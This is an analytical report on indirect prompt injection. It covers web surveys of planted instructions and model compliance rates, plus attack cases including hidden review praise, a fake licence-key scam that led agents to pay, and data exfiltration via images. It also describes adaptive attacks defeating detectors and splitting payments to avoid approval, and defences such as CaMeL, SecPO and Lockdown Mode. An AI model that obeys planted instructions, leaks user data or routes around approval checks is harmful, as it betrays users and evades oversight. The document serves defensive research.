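It would be harder to show that hidden text changed the outcome in hiring than in peer review. ICLR makes its reviews public, even for rejected papers, so researchers can compare a model's assessment with the human one. A job applicant normally never sees the software's score. If she hides a sentence in her CV and gets an interview, her qualifications may be the reason, or a recruiter may have read the CV without using AI. Proving that the sentence changed the outcome would require the employer's records, a second run of the same software on the CV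 without the hidden text, and evidence that the recruiter relied on the score.

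## How common are planted instructions, and how often do models obey them?

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses and found 15,387 planted instructions. Most asked for nonsense or tried to stop AI companies from using the page, and very few tried to steal anything. Like the hidden sentence in the CV, 48 of them, on 23 websites, told hiring software to favour a candidate. When the researchers showed 100 of the planted instructions to 13 models, the models obeyed in fewer than 2 percent of runs.

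The search could only find instructions with familiar wording, and most of the people who wrote them had put little effort into making them work, so the result doesn't show that planted instructions in general fail 98 percent of the time.

### Counting instructions on the web

Khodayari and colleagues worked mainly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and processed about half of its October 2025 edition. They searched it for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, most of them variations on telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions. They then reviewed the matches, grouping near-identical ones. Of 27,860 matches in Common Crawl, 12,075 were real instructions to a machine. Many of the others came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, which quote the same phrases.

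The 12,075 instructions were on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts (a host is roughly a website), or about one address in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. The larger total of 15,387 instructions, on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts, includes results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. Because the researchers searched those services directly for the phrases, the extra results provide more examples but can't be used to estimate how common planted instructions are.

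Site operators had planted 81 percent of the instructions in Common Crawl on their own sites. Another 18 percent were in material that people publish through a platform, such as job advertisements. Only 220 instructions, under 2 percent, were in comments and other posts by visitors. The typical planter therefore edits his own page, like the webmaster with the lemon cake, rather than filing a support ticket on somebody else's system.

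The wording of planted instructions is very repetitive. Grouping similar instructions produced 363 templates, and 54 of these covered 95 percent of all cases. The most common template asks the model to return random numbers and appears 3,504 times on 373 hosts. Many of the others have high counts because a single large site repeats them. A request to tell a story appears on 1,463 pages but on only two hosts, and four of the ten most widespread templates each come from a single host. Far fewer people have planted instructions than the number of instructions suggests.

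The researchers describe the instructions as long-lived. They looked up older copies of the same pages in the Internet Archive and found that 66 percent of the pages archived a year earlier already had an instruction. But they only looked up pages that still had one in October 2025, so they missed any instruction added and removed before then. And when they revisited pages in January 2026, about a third of the instructions in ordinary page elements were already gone, often because a job listing had closed or a form had changed.

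### Mostly nonsense and "keep out" signs

Two researchers read the instructions in groups and judged what each was for and which kind of AI system it was aimed at.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Output random numbers or endless text |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not reuse this page or train on it |
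| Identify AI bots | 3,096 | 245 | Put a certain word in the reply |
| Override the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do something else |
| Improve a reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Praise a product or treat this page as the authority |
| Extract data | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt or a secret |

The rows add up to more than 15,387 because an instruction could have several purposes. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but the two overlap heavily. With only 2,042 hosts in total, at least 1,600 must have had instructions of both kinds. A site owner who asks a scraper for random numbers may well be trying to protect the page by spoiling the scraper's data. Counting all 8,894 cases as attacks would exaggerate how hostile the web is to AI systems.

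The instructions for identifying bots work like ICML's trap for reviewers. A form might contain an instruction for any AI filling it in to include a particular word, so the site's owner can tell which applicants used AI. Some instructions direct the agent to contact an outside address, which reveals the agent to the owner.

The dangerous categories are small. Of the 13 attempts to extract data, nine targeted the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) and four targeted secrets. Another 157 instructions, counted under disruption, contained commands, for example to delete a database. A model that can only write a summary couldn't run these commands, but an agent connected to a database could in principle.

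About 87 percent of the instructions were invisible to readers, usually because of where they were placed rather than because anyone had disguised them. Just over half were in HTTP headers, technical fields that a web server sends ahead of a page and that browsers never display. Others were in comments or in data meant for search engines. Instructions in the page itself were often hidden deliberately. Of the 2,939 that the researchers could still find and check, 92 percent were concealed, most often with text whose colour blended into the background.

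Many assistants fetch a page and keep only its text, so instructions in the headers would never reach them. The web count therefore includes thousands of instructions that most summarisers would not receive.

### What a search for phrases misses

Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound because their search finds openly worded instructions but may miss ones that are disguised, written in other languages, or placed inside pictures. It also misses pages behind a login and pages that show the instruction only to AI agents.

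A more serious gap is that many attacks that worked in earlier tests contained no typical phrase. The EchoLeak emails read like requests to an employee, the instructions planted in READMEs looked like setup steps, and Howard's sixth problem looked like algebra. A search for commands to ignore earlier instructions would have missed all of these. A well-disguised instruction on a web page is therefore much less likely to be counted than a joke.

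The researchers searched largely for phrases that replace the model's task, so their finding that 99 percent of the instructions try to do this outright reflects what the search can catch, rather than what attackers do in general. They conclude that defences should concentrate on detecting such attempts, but a defence built on this figure would miss the same kinds of instructions that their search missed.

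A looser search would not easily solve the problem, because it would also match more innocent text. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports that most matches in its own early attempts came from research papers and educational posts. Sewani of the security company Forcepoint writes in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* that the phrases that reveal an attack are also the ones people use to explain it. Telling them apart requires reading the surrounding page, which is expensive for a billion pages.

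### Google's scan and the 32 percent rise

Google published its results on 23 April 2026. It also used Common Crawl, whose monthly editions contain two to three billion pages. It searched for well-known phrases, had its Gemini model judge whether each match seemed out of place, and had people check the results.

Google found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and attempts to keep AI agents away. One page contained instructions meant to send agents to a second page that never finishes loading. Some site owners asked AI summaries to add useful context, which Google considers benign. Google found few malicious instructions, and those were crude. The people who wrote instructions to steal data or delete files mostly seemed to be experimenting or joking, and Google saw little sign of anyone using the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

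Between November 2025 and February 2026, the malicious category grew by 32 percent. Google does not give the number of cases at either date, so the increase could be from 50 to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. It also does not say whether it adjusted for differences between editions of the archive, which do not contain exactly the same pages. The figure is reasonable evidence that crude attempts were becoming more common, but readers can infer little from it about the danger to any one user.

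### What the security companies found

Three security companies have published examples from live websites, and all three sell products that they say protect against such pages. The examples are real, and other people can inspect the pages, but the companies' descriptions of who wrote the instructions and why deserve more caution.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published on 3 March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research team, describes the clearest case of criminal intent. In December 2025 the team found a page selling military-style glasses with a false discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve it as an advertisement, using different hiding places and disguises. Its author had labelled some of the attempts in the code, as in a test plan. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked on an advertisement checker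 in actual use.

The article nevertheless claims that attackers are "actively" weaponising prompt injection. Its twelve other examples include a page with instructions for an AI to write "cabbage" five million times and one from a spa that wanted only good reviews. Unit 42 grades severity by what the author wanted rather than what the instruction could achieve, so a bare comment telling a model to delete its database rates as critical. It classifies 14.2 percent of the cases as attempts to destroy data but does not publish the total number of cases. Some of its percentages also differ between the text and the charts. For example, attempts to get past AI moderators are 9.5 percent in one and 5.5 percent in the other.

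Sewani describes ten pages and reads most of them as serious attacks, but several look more like jokes or games. One includes an instruction to AI assistants not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking contest, so its request for a secret key may be part of a puzzle. Another has an instruction to use the word "cows" throughout any summary, and a third has a request for a poem about corn. Sewani argues that the exact sum and steps in a request for $5,000 through PayPal show that it was an attack ready for use. The request could equally be a joke, since it includes no reason for the agent to pay.

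He also takes repeated wording on different sites as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found the same repetition on a much larger scale and concluded that their data does not show coordination. People copy phrases they have seen elsewhere, and the phrase about ignoring previous instructions is famous. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared the Google and Forcepoint reports and noted that neither company had found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

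Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) provides stronger evidence of organisation. Zscaler found a website posing as documentation for a Python package. The site used off-screen text and data meant for search engines to tell AI agents that buying a $3 licence key could fix a certain error. It included a payment link and code for sending cryptocurrency, and produced a fake key after payment. Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linked to a similar site. A second scheme imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and instructed models to recommend the false address as the official one.

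Zscaler found payments to the first scheme's cryptocurrency address, but they were larger than the price of the key, so they may have come from an earlier fraud. The site also offered the key to human visitors, so even a payment of the right size would not prove that an agent had made it.

The companies' lists cannot be added together because they overlap. The PayPal page is in both Unit 42's report and Sewani's, and a page selling running shoes is in both Unit 42's and Zscaler's. Unit 42 treated the shoe page as one of twelve cases, while Zscaler connected it to the GitHub account. All of these instructions were planted in the wild, but no report names anyone who lost money or data because an agent obeyed one.

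### Criminals selling the tools

By July 2026, criminals had begun advertising tools for indirect prompt injection. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the security company Proofpoint saw sellers developing and refining them on closed forums. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the tools cost $150 a month and plant instructions in PDFs, emails, web pages and calendar invitations.

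Proofpoint calls the tools experimental but no longer hypothetical. The advertisements show that somebody expects to find buyers, but not that the tools work, since people who sell to criminals have good reason to exaggerate and little fear of complaints. If the tools do work, they could make Google's scan out of date fairly quickly, because buyers could move beyond pranks without any skill. Attacks made with them would also be hard to detect by counting web pages, since most of the formats on offer reach the victim privately. The phishing emails that Barracuda described in October 2026 also reach victims privately, though nobody has linked them to a tool on sale.

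### What models did with 100 real instructions

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions they had found would work. They chose 100 different instructions at random and asked 13 models to summarise a page containing each one. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The researchers read all the answers to see whether the model had followed the instruction and whether it had mentioned it.

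The formats differ in how much of the page's structure they keep. *Plain text* is the page with the HTML stripped out. The *HTML* version keeps the tags, scripts and comments. A *snapshot* is an outline of the page as a browser would present it. The *raw response* is everything the server sent, including the headers.

| Format | Followed the instruction | Run failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
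| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text is the most dangerous format because, as with emails, removing the formatting also removes the signs that a passage was hidden or out of place. Many developers convert pages to plain text anyway because it is shorter and cheaper to process.

With plain text, the models may have obeyed more than 3.9 percent of the instructions they received, because the instructions in some of the 100 samples may never have reached them. Plain text contains no headers, and extraction software usually drops comments, so instructions planted in either place would have been lost.

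The rate for raw responses is low partly because raw pages are long, and some models ran out of context and produced no usable answer. These runs count as cases where the model did not obey, even though it did not resist the planted instruction. Excluding them raises the rate only from 0.2 to about 0.3 percent, so they don't explain the whole difference from plain text. The remaining runs are still biased, because small models are the easiest to manipulate and failed most often on long pages. The completed runs therefore came disproportionately from models that were harder to fool.

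Small models followed the instruction in 4.2 percent of all their runs, and in 8 percent of those with plain text. The rate was 0.6 percent for medium-sized models and 1.2 percent for large ones, so it did not always fall as size increased. It was 0.6 percent for the two closed models, whose makers do not publish their size. The closed models pointed out the planted instruction most often, in about a quarter of their runs, compared with about one in twenty for the small models.

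In six runs, the model identified the planted instruction as malicious but still obeyed it, for example by switching to German. In a similar failure, coding agents warned about a false package but left it in the project.

### From 0.6 percent to a near certainty

The two closed models obeyed in 5 of 800 runs, or 0.625 percent. For a single page that is a small risk, but a busy service might process planted instructions hundreds of times. If each exposure is independent and has the same chance of success, the chance that all 500 of them fail is

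(1 − 5/800)^500 ≈ 0.044.

The chance of at least one success is therefore about 96 percent, and the expected number of successes is 500 × 5/800, or about three.

Five successes in 800 runs allow only a rough estimate. If the runs are independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.5 percent. The expected number of successes would then be between one and seven, and the chance of at least one would range from about 64 percent to near certainty.

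The page format matters even more. Khodayari and colleagues report that every group of models except the small ones obeyed planted instructions in 2.4 to 3.4 percent of plain-text runs. The closed models obeyed five times in total, and all five must have been on plain text, because four in their 200 plain-text runs would be only 2 percent. Their rate was therefore 2.5 percent on plain text and zero on the other formats. At those rates, a service that strips its pages to plain text should expect 12 or 13 successful injections in 500 exposures, while one that uses snapshots might see none.

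The weakest assumption in the calculation is that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. Many of the instructions planted on the web are copies of a few templates, and a model that ignores one copy will probably ignore the next. Suppose, as an extreme case, that each combination of model, format and instruction either always works or never does, and that a service processes the same instruction 500 times. There is then a 0.6 percent chance that all 500 attempts succeed, and otherwise none do. The expected number of successes is still about three, but the chance of at least one falls from 96 percent to 0.6 percent. Real services lie somewhere between this case and full independence. The same consistency helps attackers, who can reuse an instruction that has worked once.

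At one page in 124,000, a service would have to read about 62 million randomly chosen pages to reach five hundred exposures. A search company's crawler does this easily, but one person's assistant would read far fewer. Attackers can make exposure more likely by putting the page where agents will look, as the operators of the false Python documentation did by stuffing it with search terms. They can also send the instruction directly to an agent's inbox.

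Even when a model obeys a planted instruction, the result may be harmless. In most of these cases the model would return random numbers or tell a story, and the user would see that something had gone wrong. Khodayari and colleagues measured whether the text changed a summary, and the models had no tools to do anything else. Three obeyed instructions would become three incidents only if they asked for something harmful and reached an agent able to carry them out.

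*Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026) describes a trial that placed hidden instructions on a live personal website for 11 days in April to see how working agents would respond. Each page included one of three instructions in tiny white type, asking the agent to contact a particular address and give its own name. The site logged 59 requests, including 11 from setting up the trial. Ordinary crawlers may have made some or all of the other 48, since they can request any address they find in a page. Asking for a name helps distinguish crawlers from agents that obeyed the instruction. But such a log doesn't record agents that read the instruction and ignored it, so it can't provide a compliance rate.

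### Why deliberate attacks succeed more often

Tests with instructions written or chosen to do a specific job give very different results.

| Test | Origin of the instruction | What the model was doing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 100 instructions found on the web | Summarising a page | Obeyed in 1.6% of runs |
| Zscaler | One real scam site | Helping with code, with a tool for making payments | 4 of 26 models paid |
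| Ye and colleagues, plain command | Researchers | Summarising a page, with access to a secret file | 0–2% of trials, but 26% on one model |
| Ye and colleagues, elaborate attack | Researchers | The same | 56–70% of trials |
| ICML's trap | Conference organisers | Reviewing a paper | Most leading models obeyed over 80% of the time |

Zscaler built an agent with a browser and a payment tool that had no spending limit, and let it visit the false Python documentation in a test environment without real money. Of the 26 models tested, four paid for the key: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and two Llama models. That is a share of models, so it isn't comparable to a share of runs. Zscaler doesn't report how many times it tried each model, and one that refused once might pay on another try.

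Zscaler used its own agent and its own money, so the test does not demonstrate the "measurable real-world impact" that the company claims. It does show that an instruction already on the web could make some well-known models spend money. It is less clear how much the hidden text contributed. The visible text also described a key as necessary and offered one for sale, so an agent could have paid on the basis of that text alone, as a person might.

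In the test with the fake DeBank site, the result depended on which other sources the model had. When Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison, no model accepted the fake one. GPT-5.4 accepted it when the agent had other web sources but not the official site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given only the fake page. Zscaler reports two failures among 26 models, but they occurred under different conditions.

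How well a planted instruction fits the task probably explains much of the difference between these tests and the web sample. A request for random numbers has nothing to do with summarising a page, so a model can easily ignore it. A licence key that fixes the developer's error and a setup step in a README are both part of the job the agent is doing. ICML's two phrases also fitted easily into a review the model was already writing.

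How often an instruction works also depends on the effort put into it. A website owner generally writes one once and never learns whether it worked. Researchers test several wordings and keep the best, and a determined attacker can do the same. Published success rates for deliberate attacks therefore tend to reflect an attacker's better attempts, while the web sample contains whatever people happened to write.

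The keyword search probably widened the gap further, because it selected instructions that contain the best-known prompt injection phrases, which developers are most likely to have trained their models to resist. Planted instructions that avoid those phrases are harder to count and, judging by the tests on READMEs and emails, more likely to work.

Multiplying the number of instructions found on the web by the success rate of a deliberate attack would not give a meaningful estimate of victims. The high success rates were measured with carefully written instructions, which nobody has managed to count, while those that researchers can count are mostly clumsy. The tests also cover only models available by July 2026, so they don't give success rates for either kind of instruction on newer models.

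## Where can these attack paths be broken?

A planted instruction does harm only if an outsider gets it in front of an assistant, the assistant has access to something worth attacking, the assistant acts on the instruction, and the effect reaches the attacker or someone who relies on the answer. Removing any one of these conditions stops the attack, even if the model would have followed the instruction.

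| Case | Where the outsider writes | Why the assistant reads it | Whose rights it uses | What it does | How the effect gets out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supabase demonstration | Support ticket | A developer asks for the latest tickets | A database administrator's | Reads a private table of keys | It posts the keys in the attacker's ticket |
| Salesforce's ForcedLeak | Enquiry form | An employee asks it to answer a lead | The company's, over its customer records | Collects other leads' email addresses | A request for an image carries them |
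| EchoLeak | Email | Copilot's search retrieves it for an employee's question | The employee's | Picks out sensitive text | A request for an image carries it |
| Cline | Title of a GitHub issue | A workflow starts for every new issue | The workflow's, including a shared cache | Probably installs the attacker's package | A stolen token publishes a release |
| 0DIN's repository | Setup notes and an error message | A developer asks it to get the project running | The developer's | Runs the suggested command | The machine connects to the attackers |
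| Preprints with hidden praise | PDF | A reviewer uploads the paper | None needed | Raises its score, on some models | The reviewer submits the review |
| **Defences that act here** | Limits on who can write | Detectors, comparison with the visible page | Narrower rights and tools | Training, separate models, human approval | Blocked connections |

Companies can do little to limit where outsiders write, because support forms and public issues exist for strangers to use. The preprint attack is also hard to stop, because the chatbot needs no special permissions and the reviewer delivers the result by hand, so there is no permission to remove or connection to block.

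### Training the model to ignore planted text

Developers can train a model on documents that contain planted instructions and reward answers that ignore those instructions. Meta-SecAlign was trained this way, and its developers reported that only 2 percent of attacks succeeded against it on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office, banking and travel tasks while reading text that may contain an attack.

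Earlier tests used a fixed set of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used *adaptive* attacks, which change in response to the defence. A program tries different wordings on the agent, keeps the most promising ones and rewrites them. It got past Meta-SecAlign in 96 percent of cases. The study tested 12 defences, some of them designed to stop jailbreaks, and got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time.

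Two of the 12 defenses only change the text the model receives, as does the warning that Supabase wraps around query results. One marks which text to trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1 percent of the time, while the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95 percent of the time.

A rate of 96 percent means that an attacker with many attempts eventually found a working text for almost every task, not that almost every attempt worked. Someone who files a support ticket can't normally see how the company's agent responds to hundreds of drafts. But they may be able to practise on a copy, as Khan did with Cline's repository and Zenity did with McKinsey's agent.

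Success rates per attempt are much lower. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models. Participants had to make an agent do something harmful without showing any sign of it in the final reply. They succeeded in 0.5 percent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and 8.5 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant.

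The best evidence for training comes from Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*. They argue that Meta-SecAlign's training worked against itself. It rewarded the model for ignoring planted text, but it also held the model close to its original behaviour, which was to obey such text. Chen and colleagues changed the behaviour that the model has to stay close to. When a document contains a planted instruction, the target is now the original model's answer to the same document without it:

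P_target(answer | document with injection) = P_original(answer | clean document)

The researchers can easily compute the right-hand side because they add the injections themselves and still have the clean versions. They also trained on harder examples, each the best of 240 attempts by an attacking model to find a wording that worked on the model in training.

An adaptive attacker then had 800 attempts at each of 80 AgentDojo cases. It eventually succeeded in seven cases (8.8 percent) against the new model, compared with 78.8 percent against a version of the original model trained with Meta-SecAlign's method. The new model did about as well as the original on ordinary tasks.

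The developers ran these tests themselves, and Meta-SecAlign's figures also looked good until Nasr and colleagues attacked it. In SecPO's favour, Chen and colleagues used the strongest attack from Nasr and colleagues' paper, and Chawin Sitawarin, who helped design that attack, co-authored both studies.

A more serious limitation is that Chen and colleagues assume the agent knows which text is untrusted. They also leave out cases where it should follow instructions in that text, such as when it sets up a project from a README. The model did as well as the original on a benchmark where data has to change the agent's next action, so it hasn't simply learned to ignore everything it reads. But that doesn't show that it can tell a genuine installation step from a planted one.

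### Detecting suspicious text

A detector is usually a smaller model that reads incoming text and blocks anything that looks like an attack. Nasr and colleagues tested four, and their automated attack got past three of them more than 90 percent of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71 percent of the time. The attack had access to each detector's confidence score, which a real attacker may not have. But the texts that got through would also be hard for a person to spot. One was written as a note about company policy on rescheduling meetings, and a detector strict enough to block it would also block many genuine office notes.

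Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. Most planted instructions discovered on the web are crude, so a detector could stop the great majority of attempts but miss most of the dangerous ones.

Reports on this subject often cite a high success rate for adaptive attacks. eWeek's article on 0DIN's demonstration, for example, refers to *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), a January 2026 review of 78 studies. According to its abstract, adaptive attacks succeed against the best defences more than 85 percent of the time.

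In the body of the review, however, the 85 percent is the share of attacks that compromised at least one major platform in MCPSecBench, a test of 17 types of attack on systems that use MCP. An attack counts as a success even if it works on one product and fails on all the others. The figure therefore doesn't give the chance that an attack will work on a particular product, and it doesn't measure whether attacks can adapt to a defence.

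Maloyan and Namiot's review has a table of adaptive attacks on six detectors, with success rates from 78 to 93 percent. Only three of the six rates are above 85 percent. The review credits the table to Nasr and colleagues, but it doesn't match their paper. It lists 89 percent for PIGuard instead of 71, and it includes two detectors that Nasr and colleagues didn't test. Maloyan and Namiot ran no experiments of their own. Their general claim that adaptive attackers beat most detectors is correct, but the original paper is the better source for the numbers.

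A check that compares a document's stored text with its visible page would flag the white text in a preprint or in Elliott's motion, regardless of its wording. It would miss instructions in an issue title or a README, because those are visible.

Attackers can also get past a check that compares a screenshot with the web page's code by putting the same fake content in both. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes this check as one of several safeguards for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The notice appeared in both the screenshot and the code, so the check found nothing wrong, and the agent could click through to the attacker's site.

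### Narrowing rights and tools

Limits on an agent's permissions don't depend on recognising an attack. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tests such limits as if the attacker already controlled the model, by inserting the attacker's action into the agent's run right after its first legitimate step. Checks outside the model then blocked every attempt to send data out, in four groups of AgentDojo tasks. This is stronger evidence than a low compliance rate, because a better-worded attack would not change the result. The test covers only data theft, however, and somebody has to write suitable limits for each kind of work.

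The limits also have to be precise. Maloyan and Namiot point out that a Claude Code skill can restrict which kinds of tools the agent uses, but not what it uses them on. A skill allowed to read files can read any file, including one that holds passwords.

In the Supabase and Cline cases, the agent had rights that its job did not require. EchoLeak is harder to prevent by narrowing rights, because an assistant that answers questions about an employee's email has to be able to read it. Narrower rights could have reduced the amount of data leaked but would not have prevented the leak.

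### Keeping the reader away from the controls

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, develops an earlier proposal by Willison. It separates the model that reads untrusted text from the model that decides what to do. A *planning model* receives the user's request and a description of the available tools, but no emails, documents or query results. It writes a short program that sets out the steps, and an interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs it. When a step requires reading untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a *quarantined model* that has no tools, and stores the answer without passing it to the planning model.

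Suppose the developer in the Supabase demonstration had asked a CaMeL agent for the latest tickets. The planning model would have written a program to query the table of tickets and display the results. The results would have included the attacker's ticket. If the program had used the quarantined model to summarize them, that model might have followed the attacker's instructions and written nonsense, but it could not have added a query on the table of keys.

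An attacker might still change the data that a planned step uses. If a user asks the agent to send a report to the address in some meeting notes, anyone who can edit the notes can substitute another address. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that a policy, which is a small Python function, checks these labels before each tool call and allows or denies the call. A policy could stop the report from going to someone who isn't entitled to read it.

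Maloyan and Namiot report that CaMeL achieved provable security on 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance as comparable to an undefended agent's. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found a larger loss of performance, though in a more complicated setting where one agent hands parts of a job to several others. They divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models.

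| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The few attacks that got past ordinary CaMeL all used the handover between agents. In one demonstration, the user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address as well. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both kept to their plans, but the agent in charge put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the email. ServiceNow's agents had a similar weakness,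 because the agent that read a ticket could pass work to agents with more access.

Multi-CaMeL, the successor that Peters-Gill and colleagues propose, gives agents two separate channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter keeps out anything from a tool's output. The other carries data, which the receiving agent's planning model can't access. This stopped the remaining attacks. *CaMeLoT*, another successor, adds a check of the plan before it runs.

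On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for several agents, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point on those two models. Tasks fail partly because the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before anyone has seen that output. Stronger models are better at this, so the losses may continue to shrink.

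CaMeL appears to have given GPT-5.5 no extra protection, because none of the benchmark's attacks worked on it even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result doesn't show GPT-5.5 is immune, since the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on DTaP-Bench, which has stronger planted instructions, and 20.8 percent of them succeeded.

The loss of performance is much greater for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model has no access to the screen, so it has to write a branch of the plan for each thing that might appear there. Foerster and colleagues found that these plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four on AgentDojo. Their system retained at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models.

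An attacker can't add a step to such a plan, but he can influence which branch the agent takes. In the fake cookie notice attack, the plan already included closing cookie notices, and the advertisement displayed one for the agent to click.

Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers, is a co-author of both studies, so neither is an independent test. Both report weaknesses as well as successes, which makes their figures more believable.

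CaMeL doesn't help much with READMEs. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that these designs struggle when the steps themselves come from untrusted data. A planning model that hasn't seen the README doesn't have the steps for installing the project. If its plan is to read the file and follow the instructions in it, whoever wrote the README is in control again. SecPO's definition of the problem also excludes this case. The more dependable protection here is to limit what the installed code can reach, for example by running it on a temporary machine with no passwords or keys.

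### Blocking the way out

OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode restricts ChatGPT's features to make data theft harder. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes its release for organisations in February and for personal accounts in June. With the mode on, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. Lockdown Mode also limits or turns off Deep Research, Agent Mode, images in answers, live connections to other services and file downloads.

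Researchers found ways around the lists of approved sites that Salesforce and Microsoft relied on. Stored pages avoid this problem because no outside server receives the request. Turning off Deep Research would also have stopped the ShadowLeak attack.

An organisation's administrators can allow particular apps and actions in Lockdown Mode, and each one they allow could give an attacker a way to get data out. OpenAI says most users don't need the setting, which is probably right for someone who uses ChatGPT to plan dinners. But people who connect ChatGPT to a work inbox usually do so for the features that the setting turns off.

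Blocking connections doesn't keep planted text away from the model. Willison (2026), who approves of the setting, quotes a help page in which OpenAI says that an injection in a stored page or an uploaded file could still affect an answer's accuracy. The setting wouldn't protect a reviewer who uploaded a paper with hidden praise.

### What a person can approve

Human approval works best when the person can see what is about to happen. People can judge an email to an unfamiliar address fairly easily, but they often can't easily tell what a setup command will do.

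If Claude Code had asked the developer before running the setup command in the 0DIN demonstration, she would have seen the project's own initialisation command during an installation she had requested, but not the harmful text it would fetch. If she had approved it, the attackers would have had access to everything her account could reach, which according to eWeek could include her browser sessions, GitHub tokens and cloud credentials.

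*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives an even simpler example. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves all the code in that file. A careful developer could read each script first, but she is using an agent to avoid that sort of work.

The same study examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request lacked the information the user needed to decide (some reports involved both). The reports only cover cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often people approve harmful actions. They do suggest that people turn approval off more often than they misread requests.

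The form of the approval request contributes to both problems. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in working products show one line of raw command, which a programmer may understand but most other people won't. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically more often than beginners, but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch the work as a whole instead of judging each command. That may be a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it protects less well against a command that does its damage in a second.

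Asking a person for approval less often might help, if the remaining requests are the important ones. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) tested agents that track which data comes from untrusted sources, much as CaMeL does. These agents needed approval 1.5 to 2.6 times less often than an agent without tracking, and completed just as many tasks.

Approval systems can't stop actions that don't require approval. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an attacker split a large payment into small ones that the rules allowed without approval. This worked every time until the researchers limited the total, and then it never worked. The study used simulated approvers, but that doesn't affect this result because none of them were asked to approve the payments.

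### Better models or limits outside them?

Google and OpenAI both use a mixture of these defences, and neither expects to eliminate prompt injection. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that it isn't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on." OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares it to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached much the same conclusion earlier that month.

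Gavish describes how Google keeps updating its defenses for Workspace, which includes Gmail and Docs. Google collects new attacks from its own testers, automated attackers, outside researchers and public reports. It reproduces each attack, generates variants and uses them to retrain its detectors and Gemini. Retraining takes time, so Google can respond sooner by changing fixed rules, such as which links to remove, which tools an agent may use in sequence, and when to ask the user.

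Google then simulates attacks on Workspace with each defence on and off. This is a good way to measure what each defence contributes, but Gavish gives no results. The only percentage in the post is a 75 percent increase in synthetic data production, which doesn't measure how many attacks get through.

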